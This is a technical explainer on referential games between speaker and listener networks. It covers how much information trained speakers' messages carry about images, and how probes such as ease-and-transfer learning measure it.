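# Testing what a trained speaker's messages encode in a referential game

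## What is a referential game, and what does a trained speaker send?

A referential game is a cooperative game in which one player describes an object and the other has to pick that object out of a set. Researchers in emergent communication, the part of machine learning that studies how artificial agents come to share a code, have neural networks play it with pictures. The first network, the speaker, turns a picture into a message, which is a short string of symbols. The second network, the listener, takes in the message and chooses a picture. The symbols are numbers. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) points out that they initially mean nothing. They acquire a use only because training adjusts both networks, over many rounds, to make the listener choose correctly more often.

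After training, the messages evidently carry enough information for the listener to find the picture. It is much less clear what else they carry, such as whether someone could tell from a message alone that the picture showed a dog or that the person in it wore glasses. *EmCom-Diffusion* (Omoto and Taniguchi, 2026) calls measuring what such messages encode about images an open problem. To understand the tests researchers have built for this, readers first need to know how the game works and how much a message can hold.

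### One round of the game

The main tests use the version of the game in *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022). Suppose the target, the picture for this round, is a photograph of an ostrich. The speaker receives the photograph and outputs a message of ten symbols, each from a vocabulary of twenty, such as 7 3 3 18 0 12 12 5 9 1. The listener receives the message and up to 1,024 candidate photographs, the ostrich plus distractors drawn at random. It scores every candidate and chooses the one with the highest score. The listener is then shown the target, and both networks get a reward of 1 if the choice was right and 0 otherwise.

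The speaker never sees the distractors. If it knew that the other 1,023 pictures all showed furniture, a single symbol for "animal" would be enough to identify a picture of an animal. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains that a speaker that sees only the target cannot tailor its message to the particular distractors, so the message works against them only if it works against typical distractors.

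The choice of symbols is arbitrary. Swapping symbols 3 and 7 throughout, for both speaker and listener, would not change the outcome of any round. Reading the strings by eye therefore reveals little about what they encode.

### Where the game comes from

These games all descend from the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender observes some state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver acts on the signal, and both gain if the act fits the state. On Lewis's view, as Denamganaï summarises it, a signal has no meaning beyond the habit of use that sender and receiver have come to agree on. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) recounts how Brian Skyrms later showed that such conventions can arise through evolution or trial-and-error learning, with no prior agreement.

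Versions with deep networks and real photographs followed in 2016 and 2017. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), the speaker saw both of the two images in each round and sent a message of one symbol. Havrylov and Titov's 2017 game was much closer to the present form. According to *ReferentialGym*, by Denamganaï and Walker (2020), its speaker saw only the target and sent messages of up to 14 symbols, and its listener faced 127 distractors. Chaabouni and colleagues then raised the number of candidates to 1,024 and trained on more than a million photographs.

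### The two networks

The speaker and the listener both receive each photograph as a list of 2,048 numbers, produced by the same image encoder, a ResNet-50 (a standard network for processing images). The encoder was pretrained with BYOL, a method that uses no labels and trains a network to give matching descriptions to differently altered copies of one picture. Chaabouni and colleagues kept the encoder fixed while the speaker and listener learned the game, so the messages cannot include anything about a picture that the encoder discards.

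The speaker itself is a small network. One layer turns the 2,048 numbers into the starting state of an LSTM, a network that processes or produces sequences one element at a time. At each of ten steps, the LSTM outputs a probability for each of the twenty symbols, and one symbol is selected and becomes part of the input to the next step. During training, the selection is random, in proportion to the probabilities, so that the speaker tries different messages for the same picture. After training, the most probable symbol is always selected. A frozen speaker, meaning a trained speaker whose weights no longer change, therefore gives each image the same message every time. Its behaviour is a fixed mapping from images to strings, called the protocol.

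The listener has its own LSTM, which processes the ten symbols and produces a list of 256 numbers. A separate layer also turns each candidate's encoding into 256 numbers. A candidate's score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

The two networks learn in different ways, and the difference matters for what the speaker can pick up. Because the symbols are discrete, no error signal can pass back through the message from listener to speaker. Chaabouni and colleagues trained the speaker by reinforcement learning instead, where the only feedback is the reward. Leaving out some stabilising terms, the speaker's loss for one image is

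−Σₜ (R − vₜ) · log π(wₜ)

Here R is the reward (1 or 0), wₜ is the symbol at step t, π(wₜ) is the probability the speaker gave it, and vₜ is the speaker's running estimate of the reward. Training makes all ten symbols more probable for that image if the reward is higher than the estimate, and less probable if it is lower. The reward does not indicate which symbol caused a failure.

The listener is easier to train because it learns from the right answer. Its scores become probabilities over the candidates, and its loss is −log π(x | m, C), the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true target x, given the message m and the candidate set C. This loss, usually called InfoNCE, trains the listener to move each message closer to its own image and further from the others.

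This arrangement was unstable at first. In Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments, mean training accuracy fell from 98.9% with 20 candidates to 76.0% with 1,024, and varied widely between repeated runs. An extra penalty on sudden changes in the speaker's behaviour stabilised training and raised accuracy with 1,024 candidates to 98.3%. On ImageNet photographs that neither network had seen in training, the pairs chose correctly in 96.09% of rounds, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

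Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, kept the speaker, the encoder and the message format but trained the listener by reinforcement learning too, so its only feedback was whether it had won. Training took longer but gave better results, with 97% accuracy on new images even among 4,096 candidates. A supervised listener is evidently convenient but not necessary for the game.

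### The pictures

Chaabouni and colleagues trained separate speaker-listener pairs on two image collections. ImageNet holds photographs, mostly of animals and objects, each with one of 1,000 class labels such as "camel", "hourglass" or "bow tie". The researchers used about 1.3 million of these photographs for training and 50,000 for the final test.

CelebA is a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, each labeled with the person's identity, one of 10,177, and 40 yes/no attributes such as blond hair or eyeglasses. The official split puts different people in the training and test sets, so a network can't learn to identify the people it is tested on. Chaabouni and colleagues reshuffled the images so that the same people appear in both sets, with 169,444 images for training and 16,486 for testing. The speaker receives the faces through an encoder trained on ImageNet, which is not mainly a collection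 of faces. The pairs did somewhat worse on faces, choosing the correct image from 1,024 candidates 89.00% of the time on new images.

### How much room a message has

A bit is the answer to a yes/no question that halves the number of possibilities. Picking one image out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A message of ten symbols from a vocabulary of twenty can take 20¹⁰ forms, about 10 trillion, or 43 bits. Chaabouni and colleagues deliberately made the message space this large, whereas earlier work had often kept it small to force the networks to develop tidier codes.

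Ten bits slightly understates what the game requires, because it assumes that the speaker can see the candidate list and send the target's position. A speaker that cannot see the list has to send something about the picture itself, which identifies the target reliably only if few distractors share it. Suppose the speaker sorts all pictures into K equally common groups and sends only the group's code, and the listener guesses among the candidates in that group. With 1,024 candidates, the expected success rate is (1 − (1 − 1/K)¹⁰²⁴) · K/1,024. To reach the 96% that the trained pairs reached, K has to be about 12,800, which takes a little under 14 bits, and four symbols would be more than enough to send that.

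| What the code has to single out | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 ImageNet classes | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| One of 1,024 candidates, with the list in view | 1,024 | 10.0 |
| The target, 96% of the time, with the list out of view | about 12,800 groups | 13.6 |
| Any one CelebA training image | 169,444 | 17.4 |
| Any one ImageNet training image | about 1.3 million | 20.3 |
| Any one possible message | about 10 trillion | 43.2 |

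The speaker could give every ImageNet training image a unique message using only five of its ten symbols. Other set-ups have even more capacity, such as Omoto and Taniguchi's, which uses 8 symbols from a vocabulary of 256, or 64 bits.

The first two rows of the table show the same number of bits, but the bits encode different information. If a speaker sent only the exact ImageNet class, about one distractor among 1,024 random candidates would share the target's class on average, and the formula above (with K = 1,000) gives a success rate of about 63%. A pair that wins 96% of rounds must be conveying a distinction that is finer than class or cuts across it. The groups in the calculation could be anything the listener can recognise from the encoder's output, such as species, background colour, or a mixture of textures that no human language has a word for.

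A speaker also may not use all the capacity it has. In one of Lazaridou and colleagues' designs, a speaker with 100 symbols available used only 2 of them and still won 99% of its two-image rounds. The 43 bits are therefore a limit on what a message could hold, and many different contents could supply the 14 or so bits that winning requires. We cannot tell which content a given speaker sends by counting bits. A high success rate does not settle it either, because networks can win while their messages convey little that a person would call the content of the picture.

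### Mutual information, and why no label enters

The natural measure of what a message encodes is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the message reduces uncertainty about something else. For a property P and a message M, I(P; M) = H(P) − H(P | M), where H(P) is the uncertainty about P before the message is known and H(P | M) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If P is the class of an ImageNet picture and all 1,000 classes are equally common, H(P) is about 10 bits. A message that narrows the class down to ten equally likely ones leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, so it supplies about 6.6 bits about class. A message that leaves all 1,000 classes equally likely supplies none, though it may still single out the right photograph. For a yes/no attribute, a message can supply at most 1 bit.

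Mutual information can be misleading when it is measured on a finite collection of images. If each training photograph is given a unique random serial number, that number has maximal mutual information with every property of the photograph, because a large enough table could map it back to the picture. But a serial number can't be used to infer anything about a photograph outside the table. A useful test therefore has to measure what can be learned from messages about new images, which researchers do by training new networks on a frozen speaker's output.

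In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) relate the speaker's loss to mutual information. They start from the variant of the game in which the listener must reconstruct the object instead of picking it out. If the listener is always the best possible one for the current speaker, the speaker's loss reduces to H(X | M), the uncertainty about the object X that remains after the message M. Since H(X) is fixed by the data, lowering that loss is the same as raising the mutual information between objects and messages. With a real listener, the loss has a second term, which measures how far the listener falls short of the ideal.

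Their result extends to the game with candidates, except that the speaker now has to reduce the uncertainty about the target's position in the list, given both the message and the list. With 1,024 candidates, that uncertainty starts at 10 bits, and once it reaches zero the speaker has no incentive to convey anything more. So the reconstruction variant maximises mutual information between images and messages, but the candidate game does so only up to the point where the listener can tell the candidates apart.

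This process uses no labels. The speaker receives the encoder's 2,048 numbers as input and a single 1 or 0 as feedback. The supervised listener is told only which candidate was the target, not the word "ostrich" or the fact that two of the candidates were both birds. Distractors are drawn at random regardless of class, and training doesn't use the attributes of the CelebA faces.

If messages for ostriches still resemble one another, the most likely reason is the encoder. It was trained without labels, but an input's class is easy to predict from the numbers it produces. A speaker that builds its messages from those numbers may preserve some of that structure, or it may scramble it.

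## Why does winning the game not show what a message means?

When a pair wins its rounds in a referential game, its messages separate the target from the distractors, but the speaker and listener may still interpret the pictures differently. People often infer from success that the two interpret the pictures in the same way, and *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that some research on how agents reconcile their vocabularies rests on this inference. A made-up example shows why the inference fails.

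### A winning code with no content

If the speaker and listener both have the full list of random serial numbers from the previous section, the speaker can send the target's number, the listener can look it up, and they win every round. But a person without the list can't learn from the number whether the picture shows a bird or a teapot.

Trained speakers and listeners also win on new photographs. A list can't cover these, but a speaker could follow a rule that does. For each of fourteen fixed pairs of spots in the frame, it could send whether the left spot is brighter than the right one. If the answers are independent and split the pictures evenly, they sort all pictures into 16,384 groups. The formula from the previous section then gives a success rate of about 97% among 1,024 candidates, slightly better than Chaabouni and colleagues' trained pairs. The answers fit in four of the message's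 ten symbols, and they convey only fourteen comparisons of brightness. A speaker that receives an encoder's output instead of pixels could compare fourteen pairs of the encoder's numbers in the same way.

Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, call such codes hash codes and regard them as an optimal way to play, though not a human one. To recognise a hash code, they look at how the listener ranks pictures from the target's class. In their game the listener ranks 128 small photographs from ten classes, and on average 13.7 of them, including the target, share the target's class. A message that conveyed only the class would win 7% of rounds. If the message conveyed the class and also singled out the target, the same-class pictures would fill the top of the ranking, with an average rank of 7.35. Under a hash code they would be scattered throughout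 the ranking, with an average rank of about 60.

When Mihai and Hare's networks learned to process images from scratch, their messages were close to a hash code. The pairs won 94% of rounds, and the average rank was 57. With a frozen encoder that had learned from labelled photographs, the pairs won only 90% of rounds, but the average rank improved to 46, which indicates that their messages captured more content.

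Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) prove in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that a protocol can group pictures arbitrarily and still be optimal for picking out a target. Denamganaï proves a related result for text explanations of a language model's internal states. Relabelling every explanation doesn't change the score if the listener undoes the relabelling.

### Matching symbols to categories

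Lazaridou and colleagues made an early attempt to find out by experiment what the symbols stood for. They used 100 photographs of each of 463 kinds of object, which Ken McRae and colleagues had already sorted into 20 broader categories such as mammals and weapons. The two pictures in a round always showed different kinds of object.

The researchers clustered objects by the symbol that the speaker used most often when each object was the target. Cluster purity is the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their cluster. If a cluster holds six mammals, three vehicles and a fruit, six of its ten objects count towards purity. Some agreement arises by chance, so the researchers also calculated the purity of randomly shuffled assignments.

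The experiments used two speaker designs. One had a layer that compared the two pictures feature by feature, and the other was a generic network. In one variant of the game, the speaker and listener received different photographs of the same two objects, so they could not rely on details of a particular picture. In another, the speaker spent half its training learning to name objects from labels. In all the results below, the speakers could use 100 symbols and had the same type of image features.

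| Speaker and game | Symbols used | Rounds won | Purity | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing speaker, same pictures | 38 | 100% | 41% | 23 |
| Generic speaker, same pictures | 2 | 99% | 19% | 15 |
| Comparing speaker, different pictures | 43 | 100% | 45% | 21 |
| Generic speaker, different pictures | 2 | 92% | 23% | 7 |
| Comparing speaker, with training on labels | 88 | 100% | 70% | 37 |

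Three of these pairs won every round, yet their purities ranged from 41% to 70%, so success in the game is a poor guide to how well symbols match categories. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the symbols captured general properties of objects rather than low-level visual ones. Their numbers support a weaker claim, that symbols and categories overlap more than they would by chance.

Purity is also a crude measure. Two symbols make only two clusters, which can have at most two majority categories, so even a perfect division into living and non-living things would score low. The two-symbol speakers seemed to divide the objects roughly this way. The measure also ignores variation between photographs of the same object, because it assigns each object to its most common symbol even if most of the object's pictures got other symbols.

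### Comparing representations

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt these games and examined how the networks represent pictures. Each network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, its representation of the picture. The speaker's and listener's lists can't be compared entry by entry, because nothing makes entry 12 play the same role in both. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For every pair of test photographs, they calculated how similar the speaker's two representations were, and did the same for the listener. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities. A score near 1 means that pictures that are alike for the speaker are also alike for the listener.

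The input came from an encoder trained to recognise objects, so the researchers expected both networks to preserve its similarities. In the 96 of 100 runs that succeeded, speaker and listener scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs, they scored 0.39 with each other and stayed closer to the input, at 0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener. The game with different photographs was much harder, and only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. In that game, speaker and listener scored 0.90 with each other, and 0.40 and 0.37 with the input.

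In the same-picture game, photographs of the same object became less alike, with their average similarity on a standardised scale falling from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the speaker. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the drift came only from the networks no longer distinguishing things the game never required them to tell apart, such as two avocados. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 to −0.27, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

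These results concern representations, and a message is much smaller than the representation behind it. One symbol out of 100 holds at most 6.6 bits. Similarity also doesn't measure information. If a network multiplied one entry of every representation by 1,000, the similarities would change drastically, yet anyone could divide by 1,000 and recover the original. A score of 0.33 shows that the networks rearranged the input, but not that they discarded the object's class.

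Researchers also apply the method to messages, by correlating similarities among inputs with similarities among the corresponding messages. This version is called topographic similarity (van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues, 2020, *The Grammar of Emergent Languages*). *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) still uses it to compare visual representations with the captions that agents exchange. Topographic similarity has the same limitation, though. A code that gives similar pictures very different strings gets a low score even if a decoder could recover every property of each picture.

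### The noise test

Bouchacourt and Baroni also tested the trained networks with random numbers in place of the photographs. Networks trained on the same pictures won 95% of rounds and networks trained on different pictures won 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. Random numbers depict nothing, so in those rounds the symbol must have conveyed something other than an object.

They suggest that the networks had extracted no concept-level information. The test doesn't establish this, since a speaker could encode both the kind of object and some low-level detail, and the detail alone would be enough to win on noise. Their game also offered a shortcut that the main game in this report does not, because the speaker saw both pictures. When the researchers swapped target and distractor, the preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of noise pairs, so the symbols apparently marked a difference between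 two pictures rather than a property of one. A speaker that sees only the target can't mark such a difference, but it can still use a hash code.

*Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) repeated the noise test on a larger scale. The speaker saw only the target and sent one symbol out of 2,048, and the listener had to tell the target from 127 distractors. Both networks learned to process images from scratch, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. In some runs, the researchers randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred each picture, separately for speaker and listener. This makes a rule based on brightness unreliable, because a given spot no longer has the same brightness in both versions. They also varied whether the two networks shared one image-processing component.

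Normalised mutual information measured the overlap between symbols and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It is the mutual information between symbol and class divided by the average of their entropies, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

| Training pictures | Image component | Won, new photographs | Won, noise | Symbol-class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Unaltered | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | No better than chance |
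| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

Guessing wins 0.8% of rounds here, so the networks trained on altered pictures did no better than chance on noise. The pair that won most often on photographs had symbols with no detectable relation to class. The four set-ups rank in the same order on a second measure, based on how closely related the classes that share a symbol are in the dictionary WordNet.

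The pair in the first row won 43.4% of noise rounds, over fifty times the guessing rate, yet its symbols overlapped with class significantly more than chance. So a pair can succeed on noise even when its symbols carry class information. Failure on noise doesn't establish that symbols carry such information, and Dessì and colleagues say that passing the test is "not sufficient" to show that symbols have human-meaningful referents.

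The overlap scores are also hard to interpret because a speaker that assigns symbols at random can score well above zero. The test set has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 classes. If a speaker scattered them at random and evenly over 2,042 symbols, the number that the best-scoring speaker used, each symbol would get about 24 photographs, almost all from different classes. Within this test set, knowing the symbol would narrow 1,000 classes down to about 24, and the normalised score would be about 0.5, purely by chance. Less even use of the symbols would lower that figure. Dessì and colleagues therefore needed a shuffling test to decide which scores were significant, and 0.58 should not be read as more than half of the possible class information.

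### Pretrained encoders and drifting representations

Chaabouni and colleagues' speakers, unlike those of Dessì and colleagues, received images through a frozen, pretrained encoder. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) studied pairs with this kind of encoder in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*. They froze seven pretrained image networks and trained only small added layers to send and interpret messages. When tested on noise with 64 candidates, none of their pairs did better than guessing.

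The researchers take this as a sign that the networks do not rely only on low-level features. The encoders may also be partly responsible. A network trained on photographs could produce nearly the same output for every image of random pixels, and then no speaker could tell two of these images apart, whatever code it used for photographs.

Their messages are lists of 16 or 64 continuous numbers rather than strings of symbols. To look for higher-level features in the longer ones, Mahaut and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each message as a combination of a few active entries out of 1,024. They then examined the images whose messages lay closest to each entry. For one entry, these were black dogs on white backgrounds, of several breeds and in one case a drawing. In a collection of scenes, the images closest to the same entry showed dark objects against pale surroundings,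 including killer whales and people in black clothes, so the entry might stand for a combination of colours as much as for a dog. Such examples show that a message is related to something people can name, but not how reliably, or what else the message encodes.

The messages held detail finer than class. When all 32 candidates belonged to the target's class, pairs whose speaker and listener used the same image network and 64-number messages still won 47% of rounds, against about 3% for guessing. It is unclear how far these findings carry over to discrete messages. A version with a single discrete symbol won 78% of rounds instead of about 99%, and training with messages of up to ten symbols never raised the win rate above chance.

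*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024) reports that the older problem persists in networks with a modern pretrained encoder, DINOv2. The agents learned to tell apart photographs of everyday scenes using two symbols from a vocabulary of 40. During training, the similarity scores between speaker and listener rose while their scores with the input fell. The same happened across 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length, and with two other encoders. These agents won more often than chance on noise, unlike those of Mahaut and colleagues, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to say why the results differ.

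A speaker's and listener's representations can agree closely because both stay close to the input or because both drift away from it together, so their agreement score means little without scores for how well each agrees with the input. Kouwenhoven and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that kept all three scores high, but the agents still did better than chance when the inputs were noise. They also got no better at telling apart pictures such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree, so the penalty did not make their messages more informative about such scenes.

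Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results also make it harder to treat topographic similarity as a sign of orderly messages. Across training runs with the ordinary loss, it correlated strongly with the agreement between speaker and listener (r = 0.84). The researchers suspect that it partly measures that agreement indirectly, because a listener can align more easily with a speaker whose messages are structured.

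### Messages of ten symbols

Measures of overlap between symbols and labels suit games in which many pictures share a symbol. With messages of ten symbols from a vocabulary of twenty, a speaker can give every test photograph a unique message. Each cluster then contains one photograph, so purity is 100% and mutual information with class is at its maximum, as it was for the serial numbers. Ben Zion and colleagues note that a protocol with a unique message for every input also passes their own measure trivially. Grouping photographs by the first symbol alone avoids the problem but ignores the other nine symbols.

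Training new networks on a frozen speaker's full messages avoids this problem, whether their task is to find the image again, name its class, predict its attributes or rebuild its pixels. Mahaut and colleagues did something similar in an appendix, where they trained a linear classifier on the 64-number messages to name 52 classes of object that were not used to train the speaker and listener. It was right for 77% to 90% of photographs, depending on the speaker's image network.

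## How is a frozen speaker tested with new listeners?

Chaabouni and colleagues turned this idea into a fixed procedure called ease and transfer learning (ETL). Each new listener, or probe, is a network that starts from random weights and took no part in the original game. If it does better than chance on unseen pictures, the messages must contain information it can use.

### The procedure

1. Train a speaker and a listener on the referential game. Chaabouni and colleagues trained for up to 900,000 steps on ImageNet and 300,000 on CelebA, and kept the version whose listener had the lowest loss on a separate set of validation images.
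2. Freeze the speaker and discard the listener.
3. Run every image through the speaker, taking the most probable symbol at each of the ten steps. Store each message together with its target, meaning whatever the new listener will have to produce, such as the image's class.
4. Train a new listener on these stored pairs for 10,000 steps.
5. Record its learning curve over those steps and its final score.
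6. Repeat with other new listeners and other speakers.

Freezing the speaker stops it from adapting its messages to the new task. Otherwise, the score would depend on what the speaker could learn to send instead of what it already sends.

The final score indicates how much a new listener can learn from the messages, and the curve indicates how quickly. Both are most informative when measured on images the new listener has not trained on. Vital and colleagues state that their scores come from test images, while Chaabouni and colleagues mention only a "training curve" and don't say which images their scores come from.

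Repeating the test reduces the effect of chance on the results. Two speakers that win equally often can send very different messages. When Chaabouni and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained pairs on faces without further training, the two most different pairs won 28% and 68% of rounds, though their ImageNet scores were only 0.23 points apart. A new listener's result also depends on its random starting weights and the order of its examples. The researchers therefore train three new listeners for each speaker and repeat the whole experiment with ten random seeds. From a population of N speakers trained together, they test N or five, whichever is smaller. This requires 30 training runs per task for single pairs and 150 for populations of five or more.

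### One message reader, four tasks

Every new listener begins with a message reader built like the one in the original listener. It replaces each symbol with a list of ten numbers, learned during training, and passes the lists in order through an LSTM with 512 units. The LSTM's last output, 512 numbers, represents the whole message. The reader has about 1.1 million adjustable weights, so it can learn fairly complex codes. For example, it can learn that symbol 7 goes with dogs after a 3 but with cars after a 12, which a method that weighed each symbol separately could not.

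The second component, the head, changes with the task.

| Test | What the new listener receives | What it has to produce | Training loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Message and 4,096 candidates | The target's place among the candidates | InfoNCE | Share correct |
| Classification | Message | One of 1,000 classes (ImageNet) or one of 10,177 people (CelebA) | Cross-entropy | Share correct |
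| Attribute | Message | Yes or no for each of 40 attributes (CelebA) | Binary cross-entropy | Share correct, averaged over attributes |
| Reconstruction | Message | The picture, at 64 × 64 pixels (CelebA) | Squared error | Final loss, where lower is better |

Cross-entropy is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the network assigned to the right answer. Binary cross-entropy is the same measure for yes/no questions.

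The discrimination head is the one from the original game. Vital and colleagues also add random noise to the speaker's input and to the candidates, which makes the task even harder. Their classification head is a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and one output per class, and they train a separate model of the same kind for each attribute. The reconstruction head arranges the message's representation as a 4 × 4 grid, then doubles the grid's width and height four times to produce a 64 × 64 colour picture.

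### Where the procedure comes from

*Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) measures how easily new listeners learn a frozen speaker's code. Its game had 32 objects, each a combination of one of eight colours and one of four shapes. The speaker sent two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, and the listener chose among five objects. Li and Bowling then froze the speaker, had it send its most probable symbols, and trained 30 new listeners on the same game for 1,000 iterations. A code is easier to teach if new listeners reach a higher success rate with less training.

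They first tried the measure on codes they had written themselves. One was an orderly code in which each symbol had a fixed meaning, with one position for colour and the other for shape. For comparison, they made 100 codes by randomly shuffling which message went with which object. All of these codes give each of the 32 objects its own message, so they all carry the same 5 bits about the object. The new listeners still learned the orderly code much faster, which shows that learning curves can differ between codes that carry the same information. A plausible reason is that the orderly code has only twelve symbol meanings to learn, while a shuffled code has 32 unrelated messages.

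Speakers that play equally well can differ in how quickly new listeners learn their codes. Li and Bowling trained some speakers with the same listener throughout, and others with a listener that they replaced with an untrained one every 6,000 iterations. Both groups ended up winning about 97% of rounds, but new listeners learned the codes faster from speakers whose listeners had been replaced.

ETL keeps the frozen speaker and the new listeners but gives the listeners a different task from the one the speaker's code arose to solve. Chaabouni and colleagues took the idea of changing the task from computer vision, where researchers use linear evaluation, also called linear probing, to judge the features of image encoders trained without labels. They freeze the encoder and train a one-layer classifier on its output. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026)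 describes this as logistic regression on the encoder's features, scored on images held out from the classifier's training. In *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), the paper that introduced BYOL, a linear classifier on a frozen ResNet-50 classified 74.3% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. The speakers in Chaabouni and colleagues' game receive their pictures through an encoder of this kind.

In ETL, the message takes the place of the encoder's features. Because its symbols are arbitrary labels and their order may matter, a more flexible probe than a linear classifier makes sense. Vision researchers have also moved toward more flexible probes. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) discusses attentive probes, which learn how to combine features from many patches of an image before a linear classifier makes the prediction. They suit encoders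 that spread much of their information across the patches.

Vision researchers also commonly train several probes for each frozen network. For example, *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains five linear classifiers per encoder to account for differences in starting weights and in the order of the examples.

### What a probe's success proves

A probe's cross-entropy on new images puts a lower limit on the information in the messages. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument for probes that predict a word's grammatical role from a language model's internal representations. The argument applies unchanged to messages.

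In the formula I(P; M) = H(P) − H(P | M), for the information that a message M gives about a property P, the first term is easy to calculate from the labels. The second depends on the true probability p of each class given each message, which nobody knows. The probe, however, supplies probabilities of its own, q. Its cross-entropy, written H_q(P | M), splits into two parts:

H_q(P | M) = H(P | M) + KL(p ‖ q)

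The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over messages, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise. The probe's cross-entropy therefore can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, which gives

I(P; M) ≥ H(P) − H_q(P | M)

Suppose, for example, that half of all faces smile, so H(P) is 1 bit, and that the speaker sends only two messages, equally often. If 75% of the faces that get the first message smile, and 25% of those that get the second do, the messages carry 0.19 bits about smiling. The table below compares four probes that differ only in how much probability they give to the likelier answer.

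| Probability given to the likelier answer | Accuracy | Cross-entropy in bits | Lower limit on information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 75% | 1.67 | −0.67 |

The last three probes give identical answers, but only the one with the correct probabilities recovers all the information. The overconfident ones recover less, and a negative limit is uninformative. No probe can exceed 0.19 bits, except by luck on a small test set.

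Published ETL results give accuracies, and these also yield a limit. Take a new listener that is right in a share a of cases when there are K equally common classes. Assign probability a to the class it chooses and divide the rest equally among the other K − 1. This turns its answers into a probe with known probabilities, and the limit becomes

I(P; M) ≥ log₂ K + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a) / (K − 1))

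With 1,000 classes, a listener accuracy of 50% implies that the messages carry at least 4.0 bits of information about the class, and an accuracy of 10% implies at least 0.5 bits. At 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing, the lower bound is zero.

In the discrimination test, the property is the target's place among 4,096 candidates, which has an uncertainty of 12 bits, so the test can't reveal more than 12 bits however detailed the messages are. Squared error in the reconstruction test doesn't convert to bits as simply. But if the messages carried no information about the pictures, a new listener could do no better than draw the average face every time, so a listener with a lower test error than that must be getting information from the messages.

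All of this holds only for images outside the new listener's training set, because the listener could memorise the labels of its training messages even if the messages were random serial numbers.

### What a probe's failure leaves open

A probe can do badly because the messages leave a lot of uncertainty about the property, or because the probe's probabilities are far from the true ones. The cross-entropy is the sum of that uncertainty and the probe's error, so the score alone doesn't separate them.

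An extreme case shows how large the second part can be. A speaker could use its first few symbols to name the ImageNet class and the rest to describe details, then shuffle all 10 trillion possible messages at random. Each message would still determine the class exactly, so the mutual information would be the full 10 bits. But a new listener trained on 1.3 million messages would learn nothing useful, because almost every new photograph would get a message the listener had never seen, with no pattern connecting it to the others. Li and Bowling's shuffled code works the same way, but it covers only 32 objects, so new listeners can memorize it.

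Weak probes also mislead in practice. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) compared linear evaluation with fine-tuning, which trains the encoder along with the classifier. Under linear evaluation, the features of a network trained to tell real photographs from generated ones beat those of two encoders trained on puzzles about how parts of an image fit together, but after fine-tuning the two puzzle-trained encoders were clearly ahead. The researchers concluded that the puzzle-trained encoders' features were useful but not in a form that a linear classifier could exploit. The result shows that a ranking based on a simple probe can reverse, though it isn't a clean test of information because fine-tuning also changes the features.

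Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest limit. Others prefer simple probes, arguing that a powerful one may learn the task itself. By Pimentel and colleagues' reasoning, the best of ETL's three new listeners, chosen on validation images, would give a tighter limit than the average. The average better indicates what a typical new listener can learn.

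Showing that information is absent requires a different argument. By the data-processing inequality, processing can't add information, so a message can't carry more about a property than the encoder's output does. The 43-bit limit also applies.

### Full settings and missing symbols

Vital and colleagues repeated the four tests and published the settings for each, citing a "lack of description and reproducibility" in the original. Chaabouni and colleagues gave the ETL learning rate, batch size and number of candidates in a table and described the reconstruction head in detail, but said little about the classification and attribute heads. The two versions also differ in how much training the new listeners get. The numbers of passes below are calculated from the batch sizes and training set sizes.

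| Setting | Chaabouni and colleagues | Vital and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images per training step | 4,096 (128 for reconstruction) | 128 (4,096 for discrimination) |
| Training steps | 10,000 | 10,000 (30,000 for ImageNet classes) |
| Passes through ImageNet when learning classes | about 32 | about 3 |
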